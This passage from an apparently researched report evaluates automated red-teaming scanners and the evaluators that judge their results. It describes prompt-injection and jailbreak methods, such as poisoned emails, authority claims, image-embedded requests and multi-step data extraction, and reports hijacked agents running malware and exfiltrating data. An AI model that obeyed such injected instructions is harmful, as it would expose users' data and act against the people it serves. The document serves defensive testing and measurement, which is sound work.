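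Red Hat, which sells software for running AI systems, uses the term "closed loop" for a demonstration that pairs guardrails with tests by garak (*Guardrails and Evaluations Closed Loop AI Security*, 2026). The short description explains the testing but not how a finding becomes a guardrail or who approves it. Red Hat's separate *F5 AI Guardrails quickstart* describes F5's scanner as continuously attacking an application and feeding its findings back into the guardrail settings. F5's own page adds that the process includes human approval.

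All these products generate prompts or guardrails as fixes. None of the vendors describes a scanner that would add output encoding to the shop's staff page or put a limit in its payment software, although these were the two flaws with well-understood repairs. Vendors can sell filters as an automatic fix more easily because they can install the same kind in front of thousands of applications without touching their code. Anaconda, which owns Enkrypt AI, does sell code repairs, but for a different problem. Help Net Security's *Anaconda Vulnerability Remediation tests Python security fixes in customer environments* (2026) describes a service in which customers submit flaws in the Python packages they use, and Anaconda's experts and AI agents produce a fix and test it against the customer's setup.

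### Setting up a scan by hand

A scanner has to connect to an application before it can test it. Geoff Walton, who tests clients' software for the consultancy TrustedSec, published a small tool for testing LLM applications in 2025 because connecting the existing frameworks took too long. He expected newer products to make it obsolete, but Walton (2026) reports in *LLMHaxor Update* that they have made connecting easier and that it still takes work. With garak, a tester can often connect to an application by adjusting a short structured message. The tester still has to handle tasks common to any web application test, such as staying logged in, obtaining access tokens and noticing when they expire.

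If a login expires during a scan, the scan can keep running and produce wrong results. Suppose the developer's session on the staff page ends after 2,000 of garak's 3,000 calls, and every later attack gets the login page as its response. A detector that searches for harmful text will label these responses as failed attacks. If all the detectors work this way and the successful attacks are evenly spread, the scan will report 112 successes instead of 168, and an attack success rate of 3.7% instead of 5.6%. A detector that counts any response without a refusal as a success will count every login page as a successful attack. The developer has to read some of the raw responses to notice either mistake.

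Walton also warns that badly formatted messages can leave a tester examining the wrong layer. For instance, the shop's server might reject a malformed request before it reaches the model, and the scanner would record another failed attack. More chat applications now stream their replies over WebSockets, connections that stay open in both directions. Walton's tool could send only ordinary web requests, so he had to write an adapter. Some clients require testers to work on a machine the client provides, possibly without internet access, and many scanners are hard to install there because they need a long list of other software.

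In Help Net Security's *Training an AI agent to attack LLM applications like a real adversary* (2026), Novee says its agent can do part of the preparation by reading an application's documentation and querying its interfaces before it attacks. For example, it might learn which roles users can have, then test whether someone with few privileges can reach data meant for someone with more. Gon Chalamish, a co-founder, also describes attacks that plant data in one part of an application and then prompt an agent to read it elsewhere, which is how the poisoned email works. These are the company's own descriptions of a product that was in beta when it launched in March 2026.

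Somebody still has to write the policy that a scan tests, because an agent can't look up a refund limit that the managers have never set. Even highly automated products leave room for this work. Cisco's user guide, for example, has separate pages for choosing targets, setting up profiles and defining custom goals. John-Mathews and Combessie argue that only people who know a business, such as its compliance officers or financial analysts, can judge which failures are dangerous and which are trivial. They work for Giskard, which sells help with this, so they have a reason to stress the difficulty, but they are probably right. A generic scanner doesn't come with the shop's own rules, such as letting a customer's spouse collect a parcel but not change the delivery address.

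### Who owns the tools

Many of the testing companies have recently been bought. F5 completed its purchase of CalypsoAI in September 2025 and introduced its scanner and guardrails at the same time (F5, 2025). That month, CrowdStrike, another security company, agreed to buy Pangea, which makes guardrails (TechRepublic, *CrowdStrike to Buy Pangea, Targets Complete AI Lifecycle Protection*, 2025). Zscaler announced its purchase of SPLX in November.

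In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would buy promptfoo, for an undisclosed price, and build its testing into Frontier, OpenAI's platform for companies that run agents. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI to Acquire AI Security Startup Promptfoo* puts promptfoo's reported valuation at $86 million after a funding round in July 2025. Anaconda, which distributes Python software, bought Enkrypt AI in August, and SecurityInfoWatch's *Anaconda Acquires Enkrypt AI to Expand AI Security and Governance Platform* reports that existing products and plans will continue unchanged. On 3 November, CrowdStrike (2026) signed an agreement to buy Dreadnode, but the deal had not closed when it was announced. The price was about $95 million, according to the Wall Street Journal, as cited in Exame's *CrowdStrike mira segurança da IA com compra de startups* (2026).

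The promptfoo purchase drew the sharpest criticism, because companies use the tool to test applications built on OpenAI's models. The blog post *OpenAI Acquired the Auditor* (2026) compares it to an audit firm taking a stake in a company whose accounts it checks. Its author accepts that the tool may work exactly as before, but objects that a bank that shows its regulator a clean promptfoo report on an OpenAI model is now relying on a test owned by the model's maker. John-Mathews and Combessie raise the same concern, though as Giskard staff they have an interest in doing so.

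TinyFish's *OpenAI buys Promptfoo* claims that promptfoo's default evaluator already runs on an OpenAI model, and that OpenAI has announced no barrier between the open project and its commercial platform. If the first claim is right, an OpenAI model may evaluate whether an attack on another OpenAI model has succeeded. TinyFish's *Who owns the trust layer* compares the situation to that of credit rating agencies before 2008, whose income came from the issuers they rated. On this view, commercial interests can gradually affect which attacks the developers add and which failures they study, even if nobody falsifies a result.

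Promptfoo's founders say the tool will remain open source and keep supporting a diverse range of models and providers. OpenAI also promises to keep building the open-source project. These commitments let outsiders inspect the published tests and run them against any model, and the MIT licence lets others continue the project separately if OpenAI neglects it. But OpenAI still has an interest in the results. This matters little to the shop's developer, who only wants to find her own mistakes. A company that needs evidence for a customer or regulator would do better to repeat the scan with a second tool and an evaluator from another provider.

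Choosing that second tool is harder than the critics suggest. *OpenAI Acquired the Auditor* recommends garak on the grounds that no model provider owns it, but garak belongs to NVIDIA, which publishes its own language models. Microsoft and Tencent, which own PyRIT and A.I.G, also develop models. Security companies have a different conflict of interest. A vendor that sells both a scanner and guardrails gains if the scanner finds many problems before a customer buys the guardrails and few afterwards. This is a reason to have the scanner tested by an outsider, even without any sign that a vendor has manipulated one.

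### Vendors' counts and missing tests

Such tests are hard to find for commercial scanners. By its own account, Agent Security Index has no laboratory results and compares only facts such as licences, owners and prices. One reason for the gap, according to John-Mathews and Combessie, is that failures in LLM applications depend heavily on the application, whereas testers can run conventional scanners against a database of known vulnerabilities and count how many they detect. The two authors nonetheless put their own product first in their comparison.

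Buyers are left with vendors' attack counts, which measure different things. Fujitsu's product covers more than 7,700 vulnerabilities, while Zscaler says SPLX has over 5,000 attack simulations. Anaconda advertises more than 300 attack categories in Help Net Security's *Anaconda combines agent swarms with autonomous security testing* (2026), and Giskard has more than 50 probes. A simulation may be a single prompt, while one probe can generate hundreds. Counts vary even for the same product. Agent Security Index lists over 70 attack strategies for Dreadnode, while CrowdStrike claims more than 100 in its announcement.

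Results from vendors' own scans are also hard to interpret. In October, Anaconda publicised a four-month Enkrypt AI scan of 25,264 MCP servers and reported vulnerabilities in 73%. In December, it reported 48% for a scan of more than 64,000. The two percentages alone are not enough to tell whether the servers became safer, the larger sample included better ones, or the scanner changed.

Some outside measurements of guardrails exist. Cisco cites a benchmark by ML6, an AI consultancy, that used 80,000 prompts in Dutch. Cisco's AI Defense had the highest F1 score of the guardrails tested, 0.845 out of 1. F1 combines the share of attacks that a filter catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. It measures how well the filter sorts those prompts, but not how many vulnerabilities Cisco's scanner would find in an application or whether a guardrail generated from a finding would stop the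 next attack.

Exame similarly notes that CrowdStrike's planned integrations are not independent evidence of Dreadnode's effectiveness. Limited access also makes such evidence harder to get. Brokman and colleagues could compare four scanners in 2024 because anyone can download them. Of the six commercial platforms that Agent Security Index lists, only Enkrypt AI publishes its prices, which range from a free plan to $1,499 a month, with larger contracts negotiated.

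## How much do automated scanners find, and what do they miss?

The garak scan gave the shop's developer 168 hits, but it can't tell her what share of the assistant's vulnerabilities she now knows about. That share is the scan's recall:

recall = vulnerabilities found ÷ all vulnerabilities in the application

She is unsure of the numerator, because 168 hits may come from only four or five weaknesses. It also depends on the evaluator, and Erez and colleagues found that garak's reported scores could vary by up to ±33% depending on which one was used. The denominator is the bigger problem, since nobody has a full list of an application's vulnerabilities. An attacker can write a hostile email in countless ways, and some outcomes count as failures only under rules that the shop's managers have never written down.

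Conventional code scanners are easier to score because a flaw in code has a specific location, unlike an assistant's tendency to obey hidden instructions. *RealVuln* (2026), a benchmark of code scanners on real-world code, requires each LLM-based scanner to report the type, file and line number of every flaw, which makes the reports easy to check. It then computes F3, a variant of the F1 score that gives recall more weight than precision (the share of reports that are correct).

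Researchers therefore evaluate these tools in three other ways. They can plant flaws in a test application and count how many a tool finds, which gives true recall, but only for flaws like the planted ones. They can run several tools on the same target, as Brokman and colleagues did with four scanners, and see what each one missed that another found, though this doesn't reveal weaknesses that they all missed. Or they can count how many attack techniques from a published list the tool gets to work, which measures how broadly it searches.

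A scanner's attack success rate is the share of its attempts that succeed, so it doesn't measure recall, the share of existing weaknesses the scanner finds. Suppose an assistant has ten weaknesses. One scanner succeeds in 90 of 100 attempts but exploits the same weakness each time, while another succeeds in 30 of 100 and exploits six different weaknesses. The first has the higher success rate, but its recall is 10%, compared with 60% for the second.

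### Finding planted instructions

He, Miculicich and colleagues (2026), in *PI-Hunter*, measured recall on planted prompt injections. Their tool differs from garak in that it doesn't write attacks. It assumes that hostile text may already be sitting in the emails, documents or web pages that an agent reads, and it writes ordinary user requests that lead the agent to that text. The search works like this:

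1. PI-Hunter examines the agent's tools and picks out those that bring in outside content, such as a function that fetches unread emails.
2. For each of these, it writes a realistic request that makes the agent read the content and quote or closely summarise it.
3. It runs the agent, and a model checks the record of what the agent read and did for signs of a planted instruction.
4. It changes the requests in response, for example by asking for older emails or a longer period.
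5. When it has confirmed an injection, it temporarily blocks the instruction or its source, so that the search moves on to others.

The researchers tested PI-Hunter on AgentDojo and AgentDyn, two benchmarks in which agents work in simulated environments. They compared it with an agent that looked for injections without a set procedure. The table gives the AgentDojo results for an agent running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, with injections written by AgentVigil, a strong attack method.

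| Measure | Agent without a procedure | PI-Hunter |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned sources found (recall) | 25.5% | 83.4% |
| Reported sources that were poisoned (precision) | 55.8% | 79.6% |
| Planted instructions found (recall) | 43.6% | 82.4% |
| Reported instructions that were planted (precision) | 67.5% | 80.6% |

A PI-Hunter report identifies the source of the hostile text and the tool that brought it in, but not the weakness that lets the text work. If the shop's developer deleted the poisoned email that PI-Hunter found, the assistant would be just as vulnerable to the next one.

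PI-Hunter was much weaker in other tests. With an agent running on the older Gemini 2.5 Pro, it found 48.0% of the poisoned sources and 48.6% of the instructions. When He and colleagues protected that agent with a filter called PIGuard, the figures fell to 29.6% and 19.4%. This drop is hard to interpret. The filter may have neutralised some of the injections, leaving fewer to find, or PI-Hunter may have missed injections that the right request might still have set off. The researchers say they have not yet tested the tool on live systems.

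Scans that used broad requests about the agent's area of work found 19.2% of the poisoned sources, while scans that used requests aimed at particular sources found 48.0%. A scan of the shop's assistant that used general questions about its work would therefore probably miss most poisoned emails.

### Counting kinds of attack

Damianakis and Psounis built AutoPI to find many kinds of injection. It uses a taxonomy, PIAtlas, that sorts injections by how the attacker constructs the text. PIAtlas has six classes, divided into 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques. Injections in one class give the model a reason to comply, such as a claim of authority, while those in another make the instruction harder for filters to recognise, for instance by switching languages.

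For every combination of a user's task and an attacker's goal, an attacker model writes one injection per sub-technique, and AutoPI tries each on the target. When an injection fails, a judge model diagnoses why, and the attacker model uses the diagnosis to write up to three variants. The search stops at the first success. Coverage is the share of techniques that worked at least once in the benchmark.

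The researchers ran AutoPI on 949 such combinations from AgentDojo, against the open-weight model Qwen3.6-35B. They compared it with PIMiner, which collects attack strategies in advance, and Climbing the Hill, an attacker trained by reinforcement learning. The success rates below come from runs that used roughly equal amounts of compute, but the technique counts for PIMiner and Climbing the Hill come from longer runs.

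| Attacker | Scenarios broken | Techniques that worked, out of 34 |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo's own stock attack | 10.4% | 5 |
| AutoPI, trying every sub-technique | 42.9% | 31 |
| AutoPI, refining only the stock attack | 68.2% | 20 |
| PIMiner | 57.3% | 22 |
| Climbing the Hill | 84.1% | 21 |

Climbing the Hill clearly has the highest success rate, but over 99% of its successful injections contained a claim of authority. If a developer used its results to build a filter against such claims, the tool's success rate might collapse while other techniques still got past the filter. Damianakis and Psounis cite a similar result for another tool, ASPIRE. A version that only refined promising attacks succeeded in 45.5% of attempts and found 24 distinct vulnerabilities, while a version that only looked for new attacks succeeded in 40.0% and found 81.

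Even AutoPI, which searched most widely, never got three of the 34 techniques to work, though one of its rivals did. An earlier test of Gemini 3.8 Flash, which the researchers also cite, found a similar gap. The model resisted a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios, but only in 36% when the attacker had to use one particular technique. The general attacker could have used that technique too, but evidently had not exhausted it.

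AutoPI's lead over its rivals is less certain than it looks in the table, because the same taxonomy guides its search and defines the score. When the researchers labelled the injections from their text alone and compared equal samples of 98 successes, AutoPI covered 22.9 techniques on average and PIMiner 20.4. On measures that don't use the taxonomy and instead track how much the injections differed in meaning, PIMiner matched or beat AutoPI across all scenarios. The evidence for a trade-off between success rate and breadth is stronger. With the same limit of 529 attempts per scenario, AutoPI broke 67.0% of scenarios with 20 techniques when it refined the stock attack, and 42.9% with 31 techniques when it tried everything.

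### Automated and human attackers

*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) compares automated attacks with manual ones. It analyses 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users of Crucible, a website with deliberately vulnerable LLM applications, across 30 challenges such as getting an application to reveal a secret. Users who automated at least part of their attack on a challenge solved it in 69.5% of cases, compared with 47.6% for users who worked only by hand.

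The study is good evidence that automation helps people who know how to use it, but it doesn't show that a scanner can replace them. Users decided when to automate, and in 187 of the 347 automated cases they also attacked by hand. Those who can write attack scripts are probably more experienced. Automated sessions also averaged 472.5 attempts, compared with 8.0 in manual ones. Mulla and colleagues acknowledge a selection effect as well, since users have little reason to automate a challenge they can solve by hand in five minutes. They work for Dreadnode, which runs Crucible and sells automated testing.

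Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025) report a larger advantage in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*. On the open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B, their own tool found 47 vulnerabilities, while three human experts found 12 with the same number of queries. OpenAI also reports a larger advantage for its trained attacker GPT-Red (84% against 13% for humans).

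These counts depend heavily on what the researchers accepted as a vulnerability. One of their examples of data leakage is a model inventing realistic personal details, which exposes nobody's real data. The experiment does support measuring how many categories a scanner covers, though. When Wei and colleagues removed the rule that made their tool cover every category, it still found 44 vulnerabilities, but in only two of the six categories.

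Human testers did much better than a fixed set of attacks in tests that the US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published in January 2025. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes how CAISI staff and testers from Britain's AI Security Institute attacked agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic has long since replaced. They developed new attacks on some of AgentDojo's office tasks and tried them on others that they had held back. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest existing one. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's other three environments.

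Repeating attacks also raised the average success rate for five chosen goals, from 57% with one attempt per attack to 80% with 25. A scanner that had only the older attacks and tried each one once would have made this model look much safer than it was.

About a year later, CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reported on a much larger test. More than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 frontier models, and every model failed at least once. Gray Swan, which sells a scanner and guardrails, hosted the competition, and CAISI helped analyse the data. The number of successful attacks differed sharply between models. Attacks that worked on the more robust models often worked on weaker ones too, but not the other way round. A scanner whose attacks were mostly developed against weak models may therefore find few vulnerabilities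 in a strong one.

Recent models resist automated attackers better. When Damianakis and Psounis attacked Claude Haiku 5.5, AgentDojo's stock attack succeeded in 4 of 97 scenarios and AutoPI, the best of the automated attackers, in only 6. This could mean that few working attacks exist, or that the tools miss attacks a skilled person would find. The researchers didn't have people attack the same scenarios, so their result doesn't show which explanation is right.

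### What scanners reach well

Scanners are well suited to checking for known attacks. Before its testers wrote new attacks, CAISI used known ones and found that the newer of two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet was much more robust.

Automated scanners can also find failures that a single piece of text triggers, even when the text has to be unusual. The successful injections from AutoPI's first pass through the taxonomy had a median length of 31 words. Writing one for each of 132 sub-techniques would be tedious for a person, but the first pass on AgentDojo ran the agent about 91,000 times in 29 hours of GPU time.

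Making many attempts matters because most attacks fail. On Crucible, only 1.97% of individual attempts succeeded, yet users eventually solved 48.8% of the challenges they tried. In one challenge, a chatbot was supposed to keep part of a database private. An automated session got the data on its 614th attempt, and Mulla and colleagues think a person would probably have given up after a few dozen.

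### What scanners miss

Attacks that need several different steps are harder to automate. Microsoft's testers describe one in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025). They first used prompt injections to learn the names of an application's internal functions, then used an indirect injection to make the application write a script that called those functions, and then ran the script to extract private data. Each step relied on what the testers had learned about the system as a whole, and they wrote the injections by hand. The team also uses PyRIT heavily, but the paper, which covers over 80 test operations, doesn't report how many flaws people found and how many PyRIT found.

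Researchers have made some progress on automating long attacks. In *Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems*, Zhu and Yang (2026) write down the series of tool calls that would achieve the attacker's goal, then score each attempt by how far through the series the agent gets. In the shop, the series might be to look up a stranger's order, change the refund account and issue the refund. An attack that gets the agent through two of these steps scores higher than one the agent ignores, so the tool can select the more promising attack to develop. In AgentDojo's Slack environment, this method had a success rate of 77.1%, compared with 58.3% for the best automatic alternative.

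The method only works once somebody has specified the harmful goal and the steps that lead to it, which takes much of the knowledge that Microsoft's testers had to supply themselves. Zhu and Yang also warn that a weak agent may look safe because it can't complete long tasks, including those an attacker wants done. If a shop moved its assistant to a more capable model, attacks that had failed before might succeed.

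A scan can also miss an entire type of input. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested a model that accepts both text and images. It usually refused typed requests for help with illegal activities, but often complied when the same kind of request appeared inside an image. PyRIT can convert attacks into images, audio and video, according to *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, but someone still has to realise that the application accepts images and include them in the scan.

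Failures of business logic, such as the missing refund limit, are the least tested. In the AutoPI experiments and those by Zhu and Yang, the researchers told the attacker what harm to cause. The success rates therefore measure how well a tool can cause a known harm, not whether it would recognise one nobody had listed. PI-Hunter isn't given a harm to cause, but it looks for hostile instructions, and a missing limit doesn't involve any. Even if a scanner got the shop's assistant to refund ten thousand pounds for a kettle, its evaluator might well label the response harmless.

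AgentDojo originally had no attack goals for running a malicious program on the user's computer, copying user data in bulk or sending personalised phishing emails to the user's contacts. When CAISI added them, the agent frequently carried out all three. Before that, a tool could have covered all of AgentDojo without revealing these failures.

Which harms belong on the list depends on the application. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that the same model might help one customer with creative writing and summarise patients' records for another. A scan of the model alone would produce the same report for both. In the hospital, a summary that leaves out an allergy could be dangerous, but an evaluator that sees only the summary cannot detect the omission. Microsoft's testers therefore start with the harms an application could cause and work backwards to possible attacks. This advice comes from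 experience, and no experiment described above measures how much scanners miss without knowledge of the application.

### Tests on deliberately vulnerable applications

Someone could measure these gaps by running several scanners on a deliberately vulnerable application and checking their results against a private list of its flaws. None of the studies above is an independent test of this kind. Crucible's applications are deliberately vulnerable, but the study compared ways of working, not scanners. The developers of PI-Hunter and AutoPI evaluated their own tools. CAISI doesn't sell a scanner, but it measured how well models resist attacks, not how well scanners find flaws.

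The shop's developer could run a small version herself. A colleague would plant ten flaws in the test copy of the assistant, including some in the page code and the refund tool, without telling her what they were. If a scanner found six, its recall on these flaws would be 60%. But with only ten flaws, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 26% to 88%, even if the ten were typical of the flaws in the real assistant. She would learn more from the four flaws the scanner missed. If all four were in the refund tool, for example, she would know to test its limits and permissions by hand.

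## Can a scanner's verdict on a single response be trusted?

The shop's garak scan labelled 168 of 3,000 responses as successful attacks. The evaluator can count a failed attack as a success (a false alarm) or a successful attack as a failure (a miss). False alarms waste the developer's time, misses leave weaknesses undetected, and both distort the attack success rate.

### How evaluators make mistakes

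Rule-based evaluators depend on exact wording. Some count every response without a known refusal phrase as a successful attack, while others check for a phrase that the attack requested. If the shop's assistant answers a request for malware with "We only do kettles here", a rule with a fixed list of refusals will raise a false alarm. Brokman and colleagues describe the opposite mistake. A model said it was willing to write unethical content, and the evaluator classified the response as a refusal because it contained the word "unethical". Another rule missed a successful attack because the response lacked an expected colon.

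An LLM-based evaluator can recognise an unusual refusal, but it may misapply its instructions for judging the response. In one of Brokman and colleagues' examples, the target's response contained both a refusal and a harmful answer to the same request. The evaluator identified the harmful answer but rated the whole response safe because of the refusal. In another example, the target plainly refused to help with hacking, but the evaluator counted the refusal as a failure because the scanner had generated a requirement that the assistant offer users a way to report problems.

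LLM-based evaluators also share the weaknesses of other language models. They may refuse to assess harmful text, which is why *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) used an uncensored model for its comparison. They can also be manipulated by the text they evaluate. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested eight defences against such manipulation and found that none was best on robustness, usefulness and cost together.

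### The first comparison of scanners

In 2024, Brokman and colleagues ran garak, Giskard, PyRIT and CyberSecEval against four models, labelled 1,045 attacks and responses by hand, and compared these labels with the scanners' own. Garak's evaluators did worst on attacks that exploit the context of a conversation or ask the model to continue a text, where they misjudged 37% of successful attacks. On Cohere's Command R, garak reported a 23% success rate for these attacks with a margin of error of 26.4%, which is larger than the rate itself.

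The LLM-based evaluators in PyRIT and Giskard were more reliable on average, though they also made mistakes. The researchers left out responses whose outcome was ambiguous, so all four scanners would probably have done worse on a complete sample.

### Garak with a different evaluator

Erez and colleagues examined a later version of garak, 0.13.2, in more detail. Their experiment went as follows:

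1. They ran 25 of garak's attack categories against Mistral Small, Command A and GPT-5-mini, with up to 100 prompts per category. They repeated each scan three times at temperature zero and collected about 23,000 responses.
2. Garak's built-in evaluators labelled every response. Grok 4.1 labelled the same responses, using general instructions for recognising a successful attack.
3. The researchers picked out the categories in which the two sets of labels differed for more than 5% of responses.
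4. In those categories, GPT-5.2 labelled the responses again without seeing the earlier labels. The researchers treated its labels as correct and counted how often each evaluator matched them.

The labels differed for more than 5% of responses in 22 of the 25 categories, and for more than half of responses in six of them. On average across those 22 categories, the built-in evaluators were right 72% of the time and Grok 4.1 was right 89%, but accuracy varied widely.

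| Attack category | Built-in evaluator correct | Grok 4.1 correct |
|---|---|---|
| Getting the model to support false claims | 2.0% | 93.7% |
| Requests for malware | 20.7% | 95.3% |
| Cross-site scripting | 63.6% | 72.7% |
| Published "DAN" jailbreaks | 65.7% | 92.3% |
| Encoded instructions | 71.7% | 73.7% |
| TAP, attacks refined by a model | 82.1% | 74.6% |
| Replay of training text | 88.0% | 79.0% |
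| Terminal control codes | 89.3% | 89.0% |
| Test strings for virus and spam filters | 100.0% | 97.8% |

Grok 4.1 did worse than the built-in evaluators in the last four categories, although the difference for terminal control codes is negligible. A rule works well when success means reproducing a particular string, as in the last row.

"Correct" here means that an evaluator's verdict matched GPT-5.2's. To check GPT-5.2, the first author labelled 200 responses by hand, and the labels matched its verdicts on 93%. That is reassuring overall, but the check covered only about eight responses in each of the 25 categories. Grok 4.1 and GPT-5.2 may also make some of the same mistakes, which would exaggerate Grok's accuracy, but this is unlikely to explain a gap as wide as the one for malware requests. Both this study and the one from 2024 come from researchers at Fujitsu, which sells its own scanner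 and so has an interest in showing the weaknesses of free ones.

The shop's developer can use these results to decide how far to trust each line of her report. Two-thirds of her hits came from encoded instructions, a category in which both evaluators were wrong more than a quarter of the time. GPT-5.2 also made several of its mistakes there, because it sometimes counted a partly decoded message as a success. The criterion seems unclear, so a better evaluator may not help until somebody decides whether partial decoding counts. The zero for continuing an abusive sentence is more credible, since Grok 4.1 and the built-in evaluator disagreed on only 1.3% of responses in that category.

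### Accuracy on the difficult responses

LLM-based evaluators look much worse in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026). The researchers sent 100 harmful requests to four open-weight models, using five attack methods. People then rated 6,642 of the responses that an evaluator called StrongREJECT had flagged as harmful, on a scale from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance). The researchers counted ratings of 3 and above as harmful.

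Four other evaluators then judged a sample of responses from this set. The researchers balanced the sample so that half the responses were harmful. Guessing would therefore be right 50% of the time, and many of the results were close to that. On responses to unmodified requests, the accuracy of the widely used HarmBench classifier ranged from 45% for Llama 3.1 8B to 58% for Gemma 27B. Another evaluator, JailJudge, scores each response, but moving the cut-off for harmful responses didn't help because the scores barely separated them from harmless ones.

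Much of this high error rate comes from how the researchers chose the responses. People labelled only responses that StrongREJECT had already flagged, so the sample leaves out most of the plain refusals, which evaluators easily label correctly. In an ordinary scan, where most attacks fail, far fewer than half the labels should be wrong. Still, the result suggests that running a second evaluator over a scanner's hits won't reliably remove the false positives, because these evaluators were tested on that kind of list.

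Two percentages in the study appear to be swapped. It describes 1,437 responses (78%) as harmful and 5,205 (22%) as harmless, but 5,205 is 78% of the total. The researchers report fewer responses at each step from harmless to most harmful, which supports the counts. If the counts are right, nearly four in five of the responses that StrongREJECT flagged were false alarms.

*What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) compares eight evaluators on a sample without this filtering. The sample contains 1,040 responses from two Llama models, and people labelled 48 of them as successful attacks. All eight evaluators agreed that 918 responses were failures and 10 were successes. They disagreed about the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 labelled successes. The table shows the counts for four of the evaluators and two percentages calculated from them.

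| Evaluator | Real successes caught, out of 48 | False alarms | ASR (true rate 4.6%) | Share of findings that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching | 41 | 27 | 6.5% | 60% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 45 | 20 | 6.3% | 69% |
| HarmBench classifier | 27 | 6 | 3.2% | 82% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 13 | 45 | 5.6% | 22% |

Of the four, OpenAI Moderation reports the success rate closest to the true one, but only because its misses and false alarms nearly cancel out. More than three-quarters of the successful attacks it reports are false alarms. Overall accuracy can also mislead when few attacks succeed. An evaluator that labelled every attack a failure would be correct on 95% of these responses but miss every successful attack.

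### When two success rates can be compared

Developers compare attack success rates to decide which of two models is safer or whether a fix has helped. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that such comparisons are valid only if the rates stand for quantities that make sense to compare and each rate measures its quantity accurately.

As an example of a comparison that fails the first requirement, they cite an earlier study that reported an 89% success rate for its own jailbreak method and 31% for GCG. The study sampled 392 responses to each harmful request with its own method and picked the most promising one, but sampled only one response per request with GCG. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 attempts, so the extra attempts alone could account for a large difference.

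Chouldechova and colleagues also tested repetition without any jailbreak by sending 160 unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B 50 times each, at a high temperature. They got at least one apparent success for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had reached 88% on this model, although that study used a different evaluator. Some of the requests were less harmful than their labels suggested. Of ten that were supposed to break OpenAI's rules on political activity, Chouldechova and colleagues judged only one a clear violation.

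False alarms also build up with repeated attempts. If an evaluator wrongly flags 1% of failed attempts, a request that never works has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm in 100 attempts. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found this problem with Best-of-N, an attack that can try a request up to 10,000 times. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate of the methods tested, but the lowest after the researchers corrected for false alarms.

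The requirement of accurate measurement is hard to meet because an evaluator's mistakes can differ between targets. The expected result of a scan is

reported ASR = TPR × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate)

where TPR, the true-positive rate, is the share of real successes that the evaluator catches, and FPR, the false-positive rate, is the share of failures that it wrongly flags. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that attackers can break exactly half the time, and an evaluator that is right about 80% of each system's responses. It reports 46% for one system and 60% for the other. This happens if it catches 76% of successes and flags 16% of failures on the first system, but catches 90% and flags 30% on the second.

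Differences between evaluators can reverse a ranking of models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a jailbreak that succeeded 24% of the time against Claude Haiku and 40% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet according to a rule-based evaluator. With an LLM-based evaluator, the rates were 64% and 36%, which makes Sonnet look safer.

Mistakes also vary by subject. Researchers checked the evaluator behind *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) against 600 human labels. It wrongly flagged 2.3% of failed attacks as successful but missed 23.6% of successful ones. It missed 33% of successful attacks in biology and 11.4% in cybersecurity. A model vulnerable mainly on biology would therefore get a better score than an equally vulnerable model whose weaknesses were mainly in cybersecurity.

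### A scan that reports 14%

Suppose the shop's developer runs 1,000 attacks on her assistant and 50 of them (5%) truly succeed. Her evaluator correctly flags 90% of the successful attacks and wrongly flags 10% of the failed ones.

| | Labelled successful | Labelled failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack succeeded | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Attack failed | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

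The scan reports an attack success rate of 14%, almost three times the true rate, and only 45 of its 140 findings (32%) are real. The evaluator is right 90% of the time, but there are 19 failed attacks for every successful one, so even a modest false-alarm rate produces more false findings than real ones.

This also makes fixes hard to judge, because a useless one can look better than a perfect one. If she installed a fix that stopped every attack, the evaluator would still flag 10% of the 1,000 failures, and the reported rate would fall only from 14% to 10%. If she instead installed one that stopped no attacks but made the assistant word its refusals in a way the evaluator recognises, false alarms might drop from 10% of failures to 2%. The scan would then report 45 real successes and 19 false alarms, a rate of 6.4%.

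If she knows the evaluator's error rates, she can work back to the true rate. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 and that amounts to

true rate = (reported rate − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR)

In this case, (0.14 − 0.10) ÷ (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.05, or 5%. In practice she would have to estimate the error rates from human-labelled responses. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the evaluator is weak, because it then divides by a small number.

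Even with this fairly good evaluator, a small set of labels wouldn't be enough to estimate the true success rate. If she labelled 100 failed attacks by hand and found that the evaluator had flagged ten of them, the real false-positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 18%. The formula gives a true success rate of 10.6% if the false-positive rate is 5%, and a negative number if it is 18%.

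A low reported failure rate can be just as uninformative. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied an LLM-based evaluator that checked the quality of agents handling real transactions, and put its recall at about 20%. A report of no failures from such an evaluator sets no upper limit on the true rate. The study looked at ordinary quality problems, but an evaluator that misses most attacks would leave a developer equally uninformed.

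### What makes the verdicts better

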